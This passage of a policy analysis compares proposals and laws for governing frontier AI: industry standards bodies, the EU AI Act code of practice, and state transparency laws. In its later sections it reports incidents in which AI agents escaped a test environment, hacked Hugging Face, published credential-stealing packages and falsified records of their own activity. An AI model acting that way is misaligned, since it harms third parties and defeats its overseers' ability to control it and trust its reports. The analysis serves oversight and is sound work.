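Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should write standards on "trailing-edge" matters, which experts already understand well, such as how a company organises its risk management. They would leave "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the latest model for a new ability, to younger organisations. These include government AI institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities before release. A separate specification would list the tests to run, and its authors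 could revise it every few months.

ISO tried to write the internet's standards but lost out to a newer organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi do not expect a newer organisation to displace the formal bodies in AI safety. Computers that follow different rules cannot exchange data, so companies wanted a common internet standard whoever wrote it. They have less reason to adopt safety standards, but formal bodies can put some pressure on them because governments refer to these bodies' standards in law and certifiers check companies against them.

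The European experience supports part of this argument. The Code of Practice, which covers the most advanced models, took less than half as long as JTC 21's standards. But JTC 21 was also late with its standards on quality management and risk management, which are the sort of well-established subjects that Roberts and Ziosi would give to formal bodies. A formal committee may be too slow even for settled matters if a law depends on its work being finished by a fixed date.

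The younger organisations are not always quick either. In 2024 several governments set up what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That was at least 18 months after the network began, as long as ISO's fastest standard track takes. Its members also had other work, and individual institutes published tests and methods much sooner. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the delay comes from getting many countries to agree, whatever procedure they use.

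Roberts and Ziosi base their conclusions only on fairness in language models, which they say is not representative. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about what it means. Under an American rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. One interviewee said that a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain. Governments would agree more readily that a model should not help anyone make a nerve agent. The objection about values is therefore weaker for the worst dangers than for fairness, but the objection about speed is stronger because the abilities that matter most are often the newest.

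That creates a problem for the proposed division of labour, because the organisations that work most closely with developers would handle the newest dangers. Formal bodies would keep management standards, for which evidence from the chemical industry is discouraging. When outside certifiers began checking the management systems required by the industry's voluntary code, researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents. Companies including Anthropic have begun using ISO's management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate can show that a company has a procedure for assessing its models, but the company may still follow that procedure and approve a dangerous model.

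### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one of these faster organisations, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's staff and experts from its member companies write briefs and longer technical reports on safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a typical example, explains how a developer can find out whether a model would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, launch a serious cyberattack, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. The report covers practice across the field rather than any single company's methods, so a reader can learn what a good test looks like but not, for example, whether Google ran one on its latest model. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety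 is still fairly immature.

The Forum cannot make a member run a test, publish a result or hold back a model. It has no inspectors and imposes no fines, and members can ignore its advice or leave. Its reports are still useful, because companies need a common vocabulary and some shared methods before anyone can compare their results. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses and threats, but by itself this does little to help a developer learn whether its rivals are being careful.

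### Britain's plan to develop best practice

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. In October 2026 it announced that it would help developers work out common technical practices for making their most capable models. The prime minister had promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing such models securely and with suitable transparency. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during a model's development.

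The institute hopes that these practices can "later inform formal technical standards". Roberts and Ziosi proposed a similar arrangement, in which a small expert body writes first and a formal committee follows once the practice has settled. This may work better than starting with a committee, because the institute's staff have tested the models and know which methods fail.

But the institute says it is not trying to impose requirements, and it has no power to do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises its record, which includes finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it cannot legally make companies share their models, that it depends on their goodwill, and that its access has been under threat. This dependence could affect the practices it recommends. If the institute proposed something burdensome,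 such as a long wait before a company uses a new model internally, it would still have to ask the developers that disliked the idea for access to their next models.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a stronger body on 14 July 2026. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that the government's sudden action against two Anthropic models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, and neither side had an established procedure to follow. Hassabis had spent months discussing his plan with the Trump administration, European officials and other developers.

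In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power. The federal government would oversee it. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on its board.

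The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them as AI improved. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from and whether its developer published its weights or not. At first, developers would volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could offer a Frontier-class model in the United States only if it had passed them. Less capable models, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

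Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months, far more often than ISO revises a standard. He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough, which would raise the same antitrust problems as any joint pause.

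The idea quickly gained support. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes new technology rules, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA.

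Dario Amodei favoured a firmer approach, with a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation and the power from the first day to block a model, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but also asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

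### The plan of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

By September the plan had changed. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. Most other public details come from anonymous sources who spoke to the technology news site The Information. Its *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September. Its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

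Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the government involved. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further. Both explanations rest on unnamed sources.

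The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its planned work has four parts:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set the qualifications that independent auditors must have.

The third task could make the companies' safety frameworks easier to compare, since vague wording was one of their main faults. The fourth would fill a gap in the September accord with the White House, which lets each company choose its auditor but sets no qualifications. However, the accord's signatories agreed to appoint auditors by the end of December 2026, and SAFA may not open until early 2027, so the companies could be choosing auditors before anyone has decided what an auditor needs to know.

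The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Kahn reports that CAISI had also lost another director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after about three months.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Others under discussion included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR founder Beth Barnes, the latter as a scientific adviser. The companies had not yet contacted everyone on their list.

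| Point | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working together on a standards body | OpenAI confirmed it publicly |
| Name, four tasks and candidates for its leadership | Unnamed sources |
| Federal oversight sought, then dropped | Unnamed sources |
| Launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources, late September |
| Membership rules and division of work with CAISI | Undecided in late September |
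| Power to punish a member | Not set out in late September |

The last row matters most. At the start of September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing in Europe for industry-led practices developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Without that oversight, SAFA would have to give companies some other reason to obey rules that cost them money.

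### What FINRA gets from the government

Most brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, so they cannot resign in protest and carry on as before. The SEC can also reject FINRA's rules, which makes it harder for members to write rules that suit only themselves. SAFA would copy FINRA's funding and some of its tasks, but the reported plan includes neither compulsory membership nor a regulator with the power to reject SAFA's rules.

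FINRA has attracted plenty of criticism even with them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply fully. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG, a consultancy cited by Kahn, found that at least 13 firms seemed to deserve the label in the first year, but FINRA had applied it to none. SLCG advises law firms that bring claims against brokers, so it has an interest in finding FINRA too lenient, but it worked from public records of complaints and disciplinary action.

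In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' products, and the agencies rated many bad ones highly. FINRA tries to avoid this by having more public than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public members can acquire their own conflicts of interest over time.

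The proposed design would separate three jobs. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, so no AI company could influence the definition of "safe". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and independent organisations would run the tests. Companies would also have to promise money and model access together, for several years, including access to unreleased models. At present a company grants access one release at a time and can refuse the next request. This design would protect the tester better than a carefully balanced board, but somebody would still have to find the outside money and persuade the companies to sign.

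Nguyen and colleagues also point out that an AI tester, unlike an examiner looking through a broker's accounts, may discover a state secret, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want officials to decide in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified, because a government that sets the rules afterwards will tend to classify too much.

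### What the nuclear operators had at stake

The nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than FINRA's. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, but it destroyed the reactor and turned much of the public against nuclear power. Later that year, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country has joined it.

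The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who know where to look for problems in a badly run plant. INPO grades the plant and gives the result to the operating company's chief executive. It does not publish the grades, but it has presented them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a poorly run company had to face peers who knew its grade. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined all the operators.

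Insurance gives reactor owners a financial stake in one another's safety. Under American law, if an accident at one reactor costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a careless plant pays more even before an accident.

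The example of two competing developers shows why the second arrangement is more powerful. With L = 50, a shared bill after a disaster would have to exceed 150, one and a half times the value of the whole market, to make care the better reply to a careful rival. A higher premium for going fast would need to be only a little above 27.5 if the insurer always noticed the developer doing so, because the developer would pay it every time. But an insurer needs some idea of how often accidents happen and what they cost. Nuclear insurers had engineering studies of how reactors fail and decades of operation to draw on, whereas AI insurers would have to rely on a very short record and on tests that models may recognise as tests.

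Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement, and it took the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to close it. The Commission ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors what was wrong with the management and that their plans for recovery were inadequate, and the company's leaders left in 1988.

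Nuclear plants in the United States became more reliable after INPO began work, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The regulator was also imposing new requirements during the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's part | SEC approves most rules | Separate regulator can close a plant | Federal oversight | None |
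| Joining | Required by law for most firms | Voluntary, but every operator belongs | Voluntary testing, later a condition of sale | Undecided |
| Checks | FINRA's examiners | Teams with staff from other plants | Tests up to 30 days before release | Outside tests; own tests undecided |
| Cost of doing badly | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Pressure from peers and higher premiums | Eventually, no sale in the United States | Not set out |

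Two differences make INPO hard for AI developers to copy. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded it, so one operator could show another how it ran its plant without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would learn things that Anthropic wants to keep secret. INPO's founders had also just seen an accident destroy a reactor. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming for AI developers but did far less damage.

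### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his charge of a "cartel" on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. He asked who would write the rules, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". His questions have some force because, under the reported plan for SAFA, three of the largest companies would found the body, choose its leaders and decide which models count as frontier. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry that would keep competitors, especially developers of open models, from helping to write the standards.

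The economic argument is about fixed costs. Suppose the specialists and tests needed to meet a standard cost $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A developer with sales of $40 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue, while one with sales of $200 million would spend 10 per cent. The larger company could welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. By contrast, a 30-day wait before release costs each company roughly in proportion to what the new model would have earned. A small company with a single product may still find a month without sales harder to survive.

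The obvious reply is Hassabis's exemption for less capable models, under which a small developer pays nothing if its model falls below the threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains how such exemptions can fail over time. A fixed threshold that covers only the largest developers today will cover much smaller ones in a few years, when ordinary models are as capable as today's best. Hassabis would raise the benchmarks as the field advances, which solves most of this problem as long as the people who set them want to raise them.

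An exemption may be less valuable than it sounds, however. Hassabis expects the label of frontier developer to carry prestige. If banks and government departments start to buy only from companies that have passed SAFA's tests, an exempt developer will lose sales to certified rivals. It could volunteer for the tests, but then it would have to pay the fixed cost. Shared testing software of the kind Nguyen and colleagues want the large companies to fund would make the tests cheaper.

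The exemption also gives a company no say in the rules. Hassabis proposed board seats for independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, and a federal overseer could have heard complaints from companies left out. The reported plan drops the overseer and leaves membership undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

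Supporters of a small founding group can cite the five DNA suppliers that wrote their industry's screening protocol. But those suppliers kept paying for human review when a cheaper method was available, so their protocol was not an obvious way to shift costs onto competitors. SAFA's founders could likewise answer much of Gomez's charge by adopting standards that cost them more than anyone else. Gomez has commercial reasons to resist a body that his larger competitors control, but a fixed cost still takes up a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

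To avoid a single dominant body, Ball proposes that the government license several private organisations to certify developers, and that each developer choose one. A developer that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. A small company could pick a certifier that understood small companies and leave one that favoured the largest. The certifiers could also pass safety information between competitors who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

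When certifiers compete, developers may choose the most lenient. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against this and has the government authorise and oversee the certifiers. It would therefore need a law, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to a private body after the White House failed to agree on even an executive order.

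## Laws passed before a major disaster

Several legislatures had passed laws on frontier AI before the White House failed to agree on an order about a standards body. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws in 2025 and 2026. Legislators had no record of accidents on which to base requirements, so they drew heavily on frontier developers' existing practices.

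### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recalls. The Act gives extra duties to developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on one model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold of 10^25 operations, and then has four main duties:

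1. Evaluate the model by recognised methods, which include having testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess the systemic risks it could pose in the EU, and reduce them.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. But the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

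Few other governments have gone this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, but not the United States or China. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of four subjects: assessing risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous conduct and reporting incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

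### Writing the code of practice

The Act required the AI Office to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025, so that developers would know how to carry out these duties. The office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups signed up. The experts published three drafts for comment and finished ten weeks late, on 10 July. Developers had separate workshops with the experts, and campaign groups complained that this gave the companies too much influence. The workshops probably did give developers more influence than other participants, but developers also knew which tests were practical.

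The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Much of it resembles the safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. A signatory writes a framework and examines at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it defines levels of risk and decides which it would accept. If it finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

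The code adds requirements that a company's own policy usually lacks. Developers send the AI Office their framework and, before releasing a model, a report with the test results and their reasons for thinking the model safe enough. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. A first report on a serious incident is due within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days if it is a cybersecurity breach, and within fifteen days at most for other incidents.

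The developer still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but it has to justify that limit to a regulator, which can compare the developer's reasoning with that of its rivals. The public sees much less, since signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce the risk.

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to LawAI, the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". A company that does not sign has to prove that its own method is adequate. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a formal European standard would, but those standards are late.

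### Signatories and refusals

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the code might slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, because it considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules excessive. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

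Meta refused to sign the code but still had to comply with the Act, so it gained less from refusing than a nanomaterial company did from ignoring a voluntary reporting scheme. Much of the high take-up is probably due to the Act. Most of the large signatories also had safety frameworks already, so accepting the safety chapter took them little extra work.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the EU's rules will change what companies do elsewhere. When the EU tightened its privacy law, many companies rebuilt their systems for all their customers, because running two versions cost more. One argument is that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the fuller paperwork only to Europeans. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and training a separate, less safe model for other markets would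 be expensive. The rules therefore seem more likely to spread safeguards built into a model than reports and risk assessments.

### An attack without physical damage

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Its investigations tend to be slow. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it took two years from opening its case against X to issuing the first fine, in December 2025. Four months is too short to judge the AI Act by its fines, and how developers have reported incidents is more informative.

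In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that the wording of the Act required this. An incident is "serious" under the Act only if it leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
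- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and nothing public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects. A developer would clearly have to report an agent that burned down a data centre, but perhaps not one that stole the software stored there. Legislators wrote the definition for AI products with a particular use and did not change it when they added the chapter on models.

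The Commission has tried to close the gap through interpretation. Its guidelines count a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and so does the code, which OpenAI has signed. One example in the guidelines is a model copying its own weights out of a secure system, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because regulators need to hear about such attacks to assess risk. But the guidelines and the code do not bind the courts, and a developer could challenge the reading.

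A second gap concerns models that a developer uses only internally. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI said that it did not intend to release the model chiefly responsible for the attack to the public. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Because of their involvement, the Act probably covers the whole incident, but it might not cover an attack carried out entirely by unreleased models.

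Other incidents that year suggest that these doubts matter. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests protecting developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do for people who report their mistakes. The code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a developer may still fear that regulators will use it to start a case.

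### California's vetoed bill

California tried to limit risk before it settled for requiring disclosure. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut the model down. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and let the attorney general see the full audit report on request, according to LegiPlex's summary.

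Supporters said that the bill required little more than reasonable care, which the leading companies had already promised. They included Bengio and Elon Musk. Anthropic concluded after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Opponents argued that the dangers were speculative, that such rules belonged in federal law, and that developers could be held liable for what other people did with their models. The last objection was strongest for models with published weights, which a developer cannot recall. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, describes major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry and a short documentary about the bill.

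Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that a law based on size might give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill's rules should depend more on where people would use a model. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. The threshold alone cannot explain the veto, though, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differed more in what they required of companies above it.

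### Three state laws from one template

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency, which led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office promised "commonsense guardrails" that would still encourage innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom also called the law a blueprint for other states.

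The legislature openly based the law on existing industry practice. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The law makes such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as MultiState reported at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text with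 one that is very close to California's and does not include the ban on release.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which its House had passed by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (MeriTalk). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template". Their main terms are:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
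|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
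| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger. New York's amended act does not include this protection, but it creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules. From January, New York and Illinois will require large developers to register and to share the cost of running the system.

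Smaller companies that train a model above the threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a very powerful model and concealed an incident would break the law without risking the $1 million fine.

### How far a company's own framework binds it

All three states require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. In California, for example, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages risks from using its models internally. The law does not specify where a threshold should be or when a model is too dangerous to release. The risk summary is due by the time the model is released, so the government is not guaranteed time to read it first.

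There are good reasons to start by requiring disclosure. The science of testing AI is young, and a safety level fixed in 2025 might have depended on a measurement that nobody could make. Even Anthropic's own threshold for automated research proved hard to measure. Disclosure lets regulators see several approaches before choosing one, and a law that requires it is easy to correct. Every three months, California also receives a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

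One objection to holding companies to their own safety frameworks is that a vague promise is easy to keep. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both release such a model, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the company that made the better promise faces the greater legal risk. A company can also change its framework and take up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, by which time the model that prompted the change could already be on sale.

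Companies can limit their exposure in other ways. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the state can enforce the framework more easily than the policy. LawAI points out that a developer can also limit what California learns about its internal use of AI by making fewer or weaker assessments, since the law requires only a summary of the ones it chooses to conduct.

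The fines are also small. A company with annual sales of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In the example of two competing developers, being careful was worthwhile only when the expected penalty exceeded half a developer's sales. Even the EU's fine of 3 per cent of sales is far below that, though an order to withdraw a model could cost much more. The American fines may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but they are unlikely to make it hold back a profitable model.

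The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the size of the fine, because a finding that a company misled the public could help investors or customers sue under other laws. Frontier developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones also must not make them about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

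Illinois's annual audit is the main attempt to find out whether companies do what they say. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have expertise in the safety of frontier models, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The September accord between the White House and six companies contains none of these conditions.

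But the company still chooses the auditor, who checks its conduct against the law and the company's own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass, just as chemical companies could be certified without polluting less. California's vetoed bill would have given the attorney general the full audit report, whereas Illinois lets the company redact the copy it hands over. Even so, an auditor with access to the company's records is better placed to notice a broken promise than a regulator who reads only the published version.

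### SB 53 in its first year

A dispute over vague wording arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework appeared to require special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it did not think this one could. It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

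A court could still decide what the framework meant, but a company that wrote an unclear rule can usually offer a reading under which it complied. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also helps the company. Disclosure did let outsiders check OpenAI, since an outside group found the possible breach by comparing two documents the company had published.

Less is known about incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. California's first anonymous summary is due in January 2027 at the earliest, New York's in 2028, and Illinois's by 2029. The duty to report is also narrow. LawAI concludes that even the Hugging Face attack probably did not count as a "critical safety incident". The theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a wider catastrophe counts only if it involves more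 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California includes damage to intangible property in that sum, which the EU's definition apparently does not, but the threshold is so high that this would rarely make an incident reportable.

One category of reportable incident does not require any harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own activity, so OpenAI arguably had to report them. But the developer itself judges whether an incident qualifies, and it can plausibly decide either way. It is also unclear whether the main model in the attack took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it did not, the reporting duty did not cover it, however dangerous it was.

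A report that does reach the state need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not allow the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to demand a technical investigation. LawAI wants developers to report escapes from control and attacks by AI as soon as they happen, whether or not anyone is harmed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed.

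California's largest case against a frontier developer so far relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, while his office continued to monitor the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (p. 1). It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

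According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If the Hugging Face attack was not serious enough to require a report under SB 53, the company probably did not have to report most of the others either. California learned of them through an investigation that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

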